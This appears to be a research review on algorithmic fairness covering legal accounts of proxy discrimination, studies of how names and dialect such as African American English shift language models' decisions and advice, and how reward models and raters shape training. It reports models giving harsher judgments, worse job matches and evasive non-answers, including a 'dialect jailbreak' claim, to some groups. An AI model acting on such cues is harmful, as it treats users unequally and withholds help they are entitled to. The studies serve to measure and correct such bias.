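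Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The experiments used only invented and public data, so they don't show how the adjuster would perform on real loan applications.

For language models, Sharma proposes using a classifier to estimate the writer's group from the prompt, then rewriting prompts that reveal the group, for example by putting dialect into standard English. This remains a proposal, and rewriting could change what the person meant. Sharma also cites an argument by Anthis and colleagues (2025) that general-purpose language models can't satisfy strict definitions of fairness, partly because the models can infer people's groups from their writing.

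### Four accounts of what counts as a proxy

Probability can measure how much a feature reveals about group membership, but not whether using it is wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for deciding when a neutral trait counts as a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes four of them and applies them to two main cases. One is a lender's model that uses postcodes. The other, loosely based on a real case, is a hiring model that marks down graduates of five women's colleges because past graduates did badly as software engineers at the company.

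| A trait is a proxy if | Postcode, for race | Women's college, for sex |
|---|---|---|
| it is strongly correlated with the group (statistical fit) | Yes, where housing is segregated enough | In one direction only |
| it predicts the outcome only because of that correlation (information value) | No | Yes, if the colleges' teaching isn't the cause |
| past injustice explains why it picks out the group | Yes | Plausibly |
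| someone chose it in order to select for or against the group (intention) | Only if someone did | Only if someone did |

Statistical fit is the easiest account to apply, but it doesn't specify how strong the correlation must be or in which direction it must hold. For example, almost everyone who attended a women's college is a woman, but most women didn't attend one. In *Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured military veterans for state jobs. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) notes that 97.7% of veterans were men at the time. The Court still declined to treat the preference as sex discrimination, partly because many men weren't veterans either.

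Prince and Schwarcz's "information value" account explains why using some traits seems like an obvious way around the law. Hellman describes a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but whose model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members are likely to have the gene for the disease. If the law bars the insurer from using genetic information, it makes little sense to let it use membership instead.

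But this account does not count postcodes as proxies, because they also reflect income and wealth and would help predict repayment even among people of one race. This is a serious weakness, because many people regard postcodes as the standard example of a proxy.

The historical account counts postcodes as proxies for race, since housing discrimination is a large part of why the two correlate. It arguably includes women's colleges too, because many other colleges once refused women. The Facebook group for people with a genetic disease is a problem for this account, since they might form one even in a society that had always treated them well. In Johnson's later version, a variable can be a proxy without correlating with the group today, as long as a chain of causes links it to past discrimination.

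The intention account fits cases in which an employer or official picks a neutral rule to keep a group out. The Court relied mainly on intention in *Feeney*, finding that nobody had shown that the legislature wanted to exclude women. Under this account, almost no variable in machine learning would be a proxy, because a model can come to rely on postcodes without anyone having chosen them to keep a group out.

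Hellman argues that there is no way to choose between these accounts as descriptions, because people use "proxy" in all of these senses. The useful question is whether the law should treat a decision based on the trait as if it were based on race or sex. Even a strong correlation between the trait and race or sex can't settle this, because the answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects those attributes.

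*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* questions whether race can be separated from its proxies at all. Its main historical example is Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who served in the US military and applied for citizenship when only white people and people of African descent could be naturalised. A lower court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" born in Amritsar was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he wasn't. Caste, ancestry and birthplace were therefore part of how officials decided a person's race. On this view, anyone who claims to remove race from such variables is assuming that race exists apart from them, and the programmer who decides what to remove is making a political choice.

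This criticism is persuasive about the labels, which are official categories and not natural facts. But measurement is still useful, because whatever race is, a lender can find out whether a model has a higher rejection rate for people whom society treats as Black, and which inputs cause the difference.

### What the law does with proxies

How European Union law treats a decision based on a trait depends on how closely the trait is tied to a protected group, as Weerts and colleagues described it in 2024. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and there is generally no defence for it. It includes decisions based on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule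 by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Someone claiming either kind of discrimination does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

Courts have not drawn a clear line between the two. British judges require that everyone the criterion disadvantages belongs to the group, and Weerts and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret the EU rules. In one case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The only people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay were men, so this was direct discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict. It found that a ban on large religious or political signs at work could directly discriminate against people whose religion requires a head covering, even though the ban also applied to political badges.

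By these standards, marking down the women's colleges looks like direct discrimination, because it affects only women. Using postcodes is more likely to be indirect discrimination, since people of every ethnicity can live in an area. The Court has also held that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin. A European lender could therefore try to justify using postcodes, but an employer would probably have no defence for marking down the colleges. Weerts and colleagues add that a language model's racist or sexist text might itself count as less favourable treatment.

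US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which usually requires intent or explicit use of the protected attribute, from disparate impact, which concerns the effects of a neutral rule. The protection against disparate impact shrank in 2026. The regulations for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, now written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), had treated unjustified disparate impact as a possible violation since the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, reverses that position. It notes that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, but has never ruled on whether this Act allows them. It also cites a 2025 executive order that aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

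The new regulation in effect adopts the intention account. Neutral criteria now count as unlawful proxies only if a lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. If the lender in the segregated town offered car loans, and its model came to rely on postcodes without anyone intending it, the CFPB would not consider this a violation of the Act.

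Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state law, which the CFPB's Regulation B rule leaves unchanged (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Lenders may also keep testing their models for proxies, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

The rule may not survive in court. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it, according to Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs. Theirs is the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and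 state civil rights protections, including those in lending, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

The intention account can also make it riskier to help a disadvantaged group. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the US attorney general told organisations with federal funding that neutral criteria are unlawful if they serve as proxies and were chosen to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. On this reading, a university might break the law by favouring applicants whose parents didn't go to college, partly to increase racial diversity. Legal scholars disagree about whether it would, and Hellman has argued that such policies are permissible.

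Illinois has gone in the opposite direction from the CFPB. Since 1 January 2026, its employers may not use AI in decisions such as hiring if the effect is to discriminate against protected groups, as Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* explains. They also may not use postcodes as a proxy for those groups, and they must tell people when they use AI in these decisions. In May 2026, the state proposed detailed rules for those notices, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026).

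The ban on using postcodes "as a proxy" is ambiguous. If it requires intent, it covers only employers who use postcodes to screen out a group. If a strong correlation is enough, it could cover almost any use of postcodes in a segregated city, including an employer's attempt to find staff who live nearby. The ban on discriminatory effects makes this ambiguity less important, because a rejected applicant can challenge the result without first proving that the postcode was a proxy.

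## How names, dialect and other cues change a model's answers

Someone who asks a language model about playground games is probably a child or a parent, and someone who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration is probably Black. The model may infer such traits from these cues and adjust its answer to fit, or the words themselves may change its answer without any inference about the writer. Both effects can be unfair, but a developer who checks only for inferences will miss the direct effect of the words.

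### Reading a user's traits from inside a model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the model has inferred a trait of the user, such as age, those numbers must contain that information. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the trait from the activations. Most use a linear probe, which only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the probe itself can't do much of the inferring.

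*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict four traits of the user, with 94% to 98% accuracy. However, a language model had invented the conversations, with instructions to make the user sound like, for example, a child or a university graduate. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how much this matters by predicting the same traits from counts of words and short letter sequences, without any language model.

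| Trait | Probe on the model's activations | Word and letter counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Simple word counts do about as well as the probes, so the probes' success may show only that the activations still contain the user's words. The model may also represent the user's traits, but testing that would take conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait. Other probing studies also rely on strong cues. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), for example, beer suggests a man and trips to the mall suggest a teenager.

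Real conversations reveal much less about a user's traits. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries who had reported their own traits. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to guess seven traits of each user with its reasoning mode turned off. Only its guesses about gender and English proficiency did better than always choosing the most common answer. Linear probes on two smaller models generally beat chance, but even the best scored only about 70 out of 100 on choices between two equally common groups, where random guesses score about 50.

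### From activations to answers

Even an accurate probe shows only proxy capacity, not that the model uses the trait. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a link between activations and answers. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of conversations. Within a set, the topics stayed the same, but some versions contained cues to a group, such as a food or a hobby, and another had neutral details instead. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. They recorded the activations at the end of that request and calculated

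$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{cued}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request only}} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the distance between the activations for the two versions. Dividing by the size of the activations for the request alone puts layers on a common scale.

Cues that the user was Black, or was a child, changed the films that all five models recommended. The change tended to be larger in conversations with a larger $s$, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 for the Black cues. Cues that the user was white did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and their correlation with $s$ was at most 0.34.

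These correlations don't prove that $s$ measures an inference about the user. Some cued conversations may differ more from their neutral versions, which would change both the activations and the films. Removing the part of the activations associated with a cue weakened its effect, at least in some models, which is stronger evidence than the correlations.

According to *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), three open models spread information about race and ethnicity over many internal features, including ones for geography, language and history, so models probably don't represent a user's race as a single label such as "Black user". *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) traces bias about names to features that respond to technical and academic content, rather than to features that recognise ethnic names. Switching off the technical and academic features reduced the bias by 6% to 34%.

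Dialect can change a model's advice even if the model doesn't identify the user's race when asked. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess users' race and to give medical, salary and legal advice. OLMo-2, a small open model, never guessed that someone writing in African American English (AAE) was Black, but its advice changed the most of the three when the prompt was in AAE. Its average answer was 4% and 8% higher than for standard English in two of the tasks, and 8% lower in the third.

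### Changing only the cue

Most evidence about cues comes from matched-prompt experiments, which don't require access to a model's activations. The researcher writes two versions of each prompt that differ only in the cue, sends both to the model, and averages the differences between the answers. If $y$ is the answer, coded as a number, and there are $n$ pairs, the effect of writing in AAE is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ y_i(\text{AAE}) - y_i(\text{standard}) \right]$$

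A small experiment shows the calculation. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, used 15 pairs of sentences, such as "I'm just trying to get by" and "I'm just tryna get by". They asked three models whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose software engineer for 7 of the standard sentences and 1 of the AAE sentences. Coding software engineer as 1 and janitor as 0 gives

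$$\Delta = \frac{1}{15} - \frac{7}{15} = -0.40$$

Writing in AAE therefore reduced the share of software engineers by 40 percentage points.

The totals mean that either six pairs changed from engineer to janitor and none changed the other way, or seven did and one changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second. That is suggestive, but Ullasci and colleagues ran eight such tests on each of the three models, so one striking result could easily be luck. The other two models showed little or no gap on this question. Llama 3.2 chose software engineer for 14 standard and 12 AAE sentences, and Phi-4 Mini chose it for 13 of each.

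The method also depends on how well the pairs match. One AAE sentence in this set has "tired as hell" where the standard version has "exhausted", so the pair differs in mild swearing as well as dialect and may exaggerate the effect of dialect. Another pair differs only in "coming" and "comin", so it hardly tests that effect.

### The first large study of dialect

The founding study of dialect prejudice in language models adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) replaced the recordings with tweets and the listeners with 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets in each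 dialect, because topics also tend to differ between dialects. The paired and unpaired tweets gave broadly similar results.

The prompts never mentioned race. A typical prompt began by saying that a person who writes a certain tweet "tends to be", and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with each of a set of adjectives. The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in 1933.

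When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more positive answers. The gap was widest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose strongest associations were all positive for African Americans and all negative for AAE.

Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make hypothetical decisions. In one test, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant with a tweet as the only evidence. In another, they had to choose between life imprisonment and death for someone who had committed murder.

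| Decision | AAE | Standard English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 points |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 points |

The difference in convictions appeared in every model that could do the test. The difference in death sentences appeared in every model except T5, where one version caused the exception. The models also tended to match AAE writers with less prestigious jobs, though this tendency was weaker in GPT-3.5. They associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, guard and singer, and least with jobs such as professor and psychologist.

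The researchers tested text with random errors and text in other dialects, including Appalachian English, to see whether the models respond negatively to any departure from standard English. Neither could account for the results. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for something about to happen, also triggered the stereotypes on their own.

Larger models understood African American English (AAE) better but were more prejudiced against people who write it. Training with human ratings made GPT-3.5's direct statements about African Americans more positive than GPT-3's but didn't significantly change its associations with AAE, so the gap between its statements and its associations widened. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers look for open racism but not for prejudice about dialect. Some reward models are also biased against AAE.

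The percentages show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict the outcomes of real trials, since no court decides a case on one tweet.

### Dialect in newer models

Prejudice about dialect also occurs in languages other than English and against groups not defined by race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. They told ten models that different people had written the two versions, then asked the models to assign adjectives to the writers or make choices about them, such as who should apply for which job.

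GPT-5 Mini gave the writer of German dialect the job that needs less education about 95% of the time. Larger models usually showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family. Dialect writers also got more negative adjectives than writers of standard German with random errors, so sloppy-looking text doesn't explain the result. Germans tend to associate dialect speakers with friendliness, but most models with a significant result in the adjective test called the dialect writer unfriendly. In the decision test, they followed the human stereotype.

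Telling a model that someone writes in a dialect usually produced more bias than showing it the dialect. In the decision test, naming the dialect had the larger effect in 88% of the comparisons with a significant difference. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named African Americans, probably because developers train models to be careful about race but not about Bavarians. The design may exaggerate all these results, because a model that must give one job to each writer can't answer that both are equally suitable.

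*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also compared stated identity with dialect, but looked at whether models answered at all. Two models were given the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects and asked for a one-sentence response. Each request either described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man, or stated no identity and was written in AAE, standard English or Singlish (Singaporean English). Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Compared with the self-described white man, Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the self-described Black man and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the self-described Singaporean man.

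The penalty nearly disappeared when prompts used AAE instead of stating an identity. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past a model's safety training. However, only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals cited a policy or said that it couldn't help. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 evasions to the self-described Black man, 116 to AAE, and 95 to standard English with no stated identity. This suggests a simpler explanation for the AAE result, which is that leaving out the identity, rather than using AAE, reduced the evasions. Singlish, with 16 evasions, fits the jailbreak explanation better.

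The other differences between groups in this study were tiny. The tone of the answers, for example, differed by at most 0.016 on a scale where 1 is the most negative. The AAE was also artificial. It was a single instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which the researchers drafted with help from a language model.

Ullasci and colleagues found that the effect of dialect depends heavily on the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 called 10 of the 15 AAE writers lazy, compared with 3 of the standard writers. But when asked whether a writer was likely to get into trouble, all three models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both groups.

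The researchers also had one copy of a model answer, a second criticise the answer and a third revise it. Another model rated the bias in each answer from 1 to 10, and the gap between the ratings for African American English (AAE) and standard English shrank for every model, for example from 2.03 to 0.38 for Claude. The model that rated the answers may itself have been biased. Asking a single model to reason step by step was less reliable. It widened the gap for Llama 3.2, which then answered that 14 of the 15 writers of standard English could be trusted with an important task, but only 2 of the 15 AAE writers.

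### Advice after a real conversation

People rarely write two matched versions of a request, so researchers have also tested how a real conversation affects the advice that follows it. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed conversations from PRISM before new questions, which were the same for every user. The right answers didn't depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, with white users and male users as the reference groups.

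| Subject | How the answers differed |
|---|---|
| Starting salary | Lower for users who weren't white; higher for women (Llama 3) and non-binary users (Qwen3) |
| Whether to see a doctor | "Yes" more often for most users who weren't white; less often for users of mixed ethnicity and, with Qwen3, non-binary users |
| Legal rights | More favourable to women and non-binary users (Llama 3) and to Black users (Qwen3); less favourable to users of mixed ethnicity (Qwen3) |
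| Government benefits | Women and non-binary users less often told that they were eligible |
| Politically charged facts | More liberal answers for Hispanic, female and non-binary users; more conservative answers for Black users |

Older users also got lower salary recommendations, more conservative answers to political questions and less advice to see a doctor. The political questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, had factual answers, so some groups were more likely to get a wrong answer.

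The differences were consistent but small. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400. In some subjects, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between groups, but with 8,011 conversations even a very small difference can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal tests, the researchers also chose the questions the model was least sure about, which are the easiest to shift. Kearney and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kantharuban and colleagues in which writing in AAE made no significant difference to recommended universities or places to live.

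Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated most of this experiment with three other models and a second set of conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360. On the yes-or-no questions, such gaps averaged between 0.75 and 2.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Individual conversations had far larger effects, changing the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

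What people had talked about predicted the advice better than who they were. With one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, the recommended salaries for two users differed on average as follows:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A difference in conversation topic added about $180 to the gap between salary recommendations, while a difference in group added $14 at most. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about job searches led to lower ones. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. A topic can therefore act as a proxy for age even if the model never infers anyone's age.

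However, topics explain only part of the group differences. Controlling for topic reduced the influence of users' traits by about 14%. The experiment also paired questions with unrelated conversations, which may make the effect of topic look stranger than it would in ordinary use.

### What a name test measures

Names are the most common cue in these experiments because they are easy to swap. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked models which of two first names best filled the blank in each of 30 sentences, such as one about someone who had just turned 45. The results cover five small models, with 60,000 answers from each, although the abstract mentions six models. The table converts the paper's estimates into odds, where 1 means no effect.

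| Feature of the name | Effect on the odds that a model chose it |
|---|---|
| Listed first | 2.5 to 22 times |
| Female, compared with male | 1.3 to 2.2 times |
| Popular in the 1980s, compared with the 2010s | 0.9 to 1.9 times |
| More popular | 1.0 to 1.8 times |
| More typically white | 0.9 to 1.2 times |

The order of the names affected the answers more than anything about the names themselves. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, but a test that always lists the male name first could not separate the effect of gender from the effect of order. Race had the smallest effect, and Llama and Gemma slightly favoured names that are less typically white.

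The models' preference for female names doesn't mean that they treat women better. For example, they chose female names even more often than average in the sentence about a fight with a spouse, where being chosen was no advantage. A preference for older names isn't necessarily a bias either, since a name from the 1980s suits a 45th birthday better than one from the 2010s.

The main objection to name tests is that a first name suggests class, age and region as well as race. If a model gives worse advice to Tyrone than to Greg, the cause may be the class that the name suggests, and an auditor who blames race will try to fix the wrong thing. Economists have faced the same problem since at least 2004, when Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers preferred applicants named Emily and Greg to those named Lakisha and Jamal.

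One reply is to use many names. Tonneau and colleagues took names from three lists that hardly overlapped, and the models' answers changed in almost the same way with each list (a correlation of about 0.99). A few odd names therefore didn't cause the result, but class still could have, because all three lists could carry the same class signal. A better reply is to match the names on other traits, as Guilbeault and colleagues did for popularity and apparent age in their study of generated CVs.

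One could also argue that a model harms Black applicants even if it is responding to class rather than race. If it marks down Tyrone's application because the name sounds working-class, he still loses the job, and most people called Tyrone are Black. This argument is persuasive about the harm, but it doesn't settle whether the model is responding to race or class. It also applies only to people with distinctive names, and many Black Americans have names that are common among white people too.

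A more serious problem is that audits can reach different conclusions depending on which cue they use. Tonneau and colleagues compared names, African American English (AAE), earlier conversations and stated identity in 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 and GPT-5.2. Names produced almost no gap between Black and white users, while AAE and stated identity often did. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significant gaps in opposite directions, so one suggested bias against Black users and another in their favour. An auditor using a single cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

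A name test that finds no gap is weak evidence that a model is fair, because the model may not infer the group that the name is meant to signal. Given a typically Black name, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black in at most 36% of cases, and Llama did so in at most 11%. The models' guesses predicted their advice better than the group the researchers meant to signal did. All three models recommended higher salaries when they guessed that the user was Black rather than white. The difference was about $1,240 for GPT-5.2 and $340 to $430 for the other two.

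Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really use, reporting the results for each one separately, and checking beforehand what else each cue conveys. For instance, African American English also made the prompts simpler to read, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

### When a cue should change the answer

Some cues should affect an answer. A model should reply in Hindi to a question in Hindi, and use simpler words for a child. It should also understand questions in African American English (AAE) as well as it understands questions in standard English. It is less clear whether it should reply in AAE, since some African American users prefer replies in standard English. Users can tell the model which they want.

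A cue is harmful when it changes an answer that shouldn't depend on it. Two people with the same job offer in the same city should get the same salary advice, whatever their dialect. Similarly, if symptoms call for a doctor regardless of the patient's ethnicity, a model should recommend one whatever ethnicity the writing suggests. Age or sex does matter in other medical questions, but a model can ask about them instead of guessing from the writing.

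Recommendations are a harder case, because people want them to reflect their tastes, and a group's average taste is a poor guide to one person's. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests how well models pick up users' preferences from past conversations. Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for ones that went against a stereotype, so people with unusual tastes for their group get worse service. Accuracy was only 17.5% when a user mentioned another person's preferences, so a woman who asks about fishing rods for her father may later get fishing advice herself.

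Models can also underuse a cue. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that take spoken questions made limited use of the cues to age and gender in a speaker's voice. That lowers the risk of stereotyped answers, but a child who asks a question aloud may get an answer written for an adult. When the prompt stated that the user was a child, most of the models adapted easily. Stating a trait gives the user more control than leaving the model to infer it, but it can also make the service worse, as Gemma's evasive replies to the self-described Black man show.

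## When training rewards a stand-in for the real goal

A model can accurately predict the proxy its developers chose and still treat a group unfairly if that proxy understates the group's needs or merits.

### Costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case is an American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Doctors considered whether to enrol each of the other patients in the top 45%.

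If $R$ is a patient's score and $Y$ is some outcome, the score is equally accurate on average for both groups when

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

This was roughly true for costs but far from true for illness. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

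Both results are possible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but a patient may still lack transport or time off work. Distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may also contribute. A patient who never gets a necessary operation has low costs, so the algorithm gives that patient a lower score.

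Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
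|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

None of these algorithms used race as an input. All three were reasonably good at finding both costly and sick patients, so a developer could not have told from accuracy alone that the choice of target nearly doubled the Black share.

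Human oversight corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the target did much more. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and costs. The new target cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

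Developers may be able to find such problems before they build a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the same three targets using only 1,024 patients' records.

### From helpfulness to a score

The hospital algorithm predicted a number and didn't generate anything. Generative models have the same problem in post-training, because developers want helpful and harmless answers but can't measure those qualities directly. (Quality filters make a similar substitution before pretraining.) Developers may use up to three stand-ins:

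1. People rate answers or choose between them, and their ratings stand in for helpfulness.
2. A reward model learns to predict those ratings, because training needs far more scores than people can provide.
3. A language model, known as an automated judge, may replace some or all of the human raters.

The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices, but they depend on the same raters.

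Reward models commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets it out, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y^1$ to answer $y^2$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)} + e^{r(x,y^2)}}$$

where $r$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for who the raters are.

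Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose 90% of the raters belong to group A, in which 70% prefer the secular reply. The other 10% belong to group B, and all of them prefer the religious reply. The secular reply then wins

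$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0 = 63\%$$

of the comparisons. The reward model fits this best by scoring the secular reply higher by $\ln(0.63/0.37)$, or 0.53 points. With equal numbers of raters from each group, the secular reply would win only 35% of the time, and its score would be 0.62 points lower than the other's. The order changes only when group B supplies more than 29% of the raters.

Group B is unanimous in this example, but its preference hardly affects the score. A language model trained to get high scores may give the secular reply to almost everyone, even though 37% of the raters preferred the other reply.

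### How raters differ

Outsiders rarely know who rated the answers used to train a model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They rated answers to prompts about gender, scoring five qualities on five-point scales. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

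Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they aren't differences in points on the scale. People in the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a few raters from a group can't represent all its members.

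Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's measure. Models trained on white or liberal participants' ratings scored nearly 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black or conservative participants' ratings. These differences may have arisen because ratings from more lenient raters change a model less. The scoring may also have contributed, since GPT-4o mini scored the new answers and its scores may match some groups' standards more closely than others'.

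People also judge a text differently depending on whether they belong to the group it discusses. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw. Training a model on outsiders' ratings can therefore make it too cautious about one group and not cautious enough about another. However, language models generated the posts, so the rate of disagreement may differ for posts written by people.

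*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found the same pattern when it analysed several existing datasets of toxicity ratings. Disagreement was linked to raters' ethnicity in all but one of them.

### What reward models score highly

Knowing who the raters are doesn't reveal what a reward model has learned, so Elle tested seven open reward models directly, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys and the answers of people in 60 groups. For each question, Elle turned the reward model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared those percentages with each group's answers.

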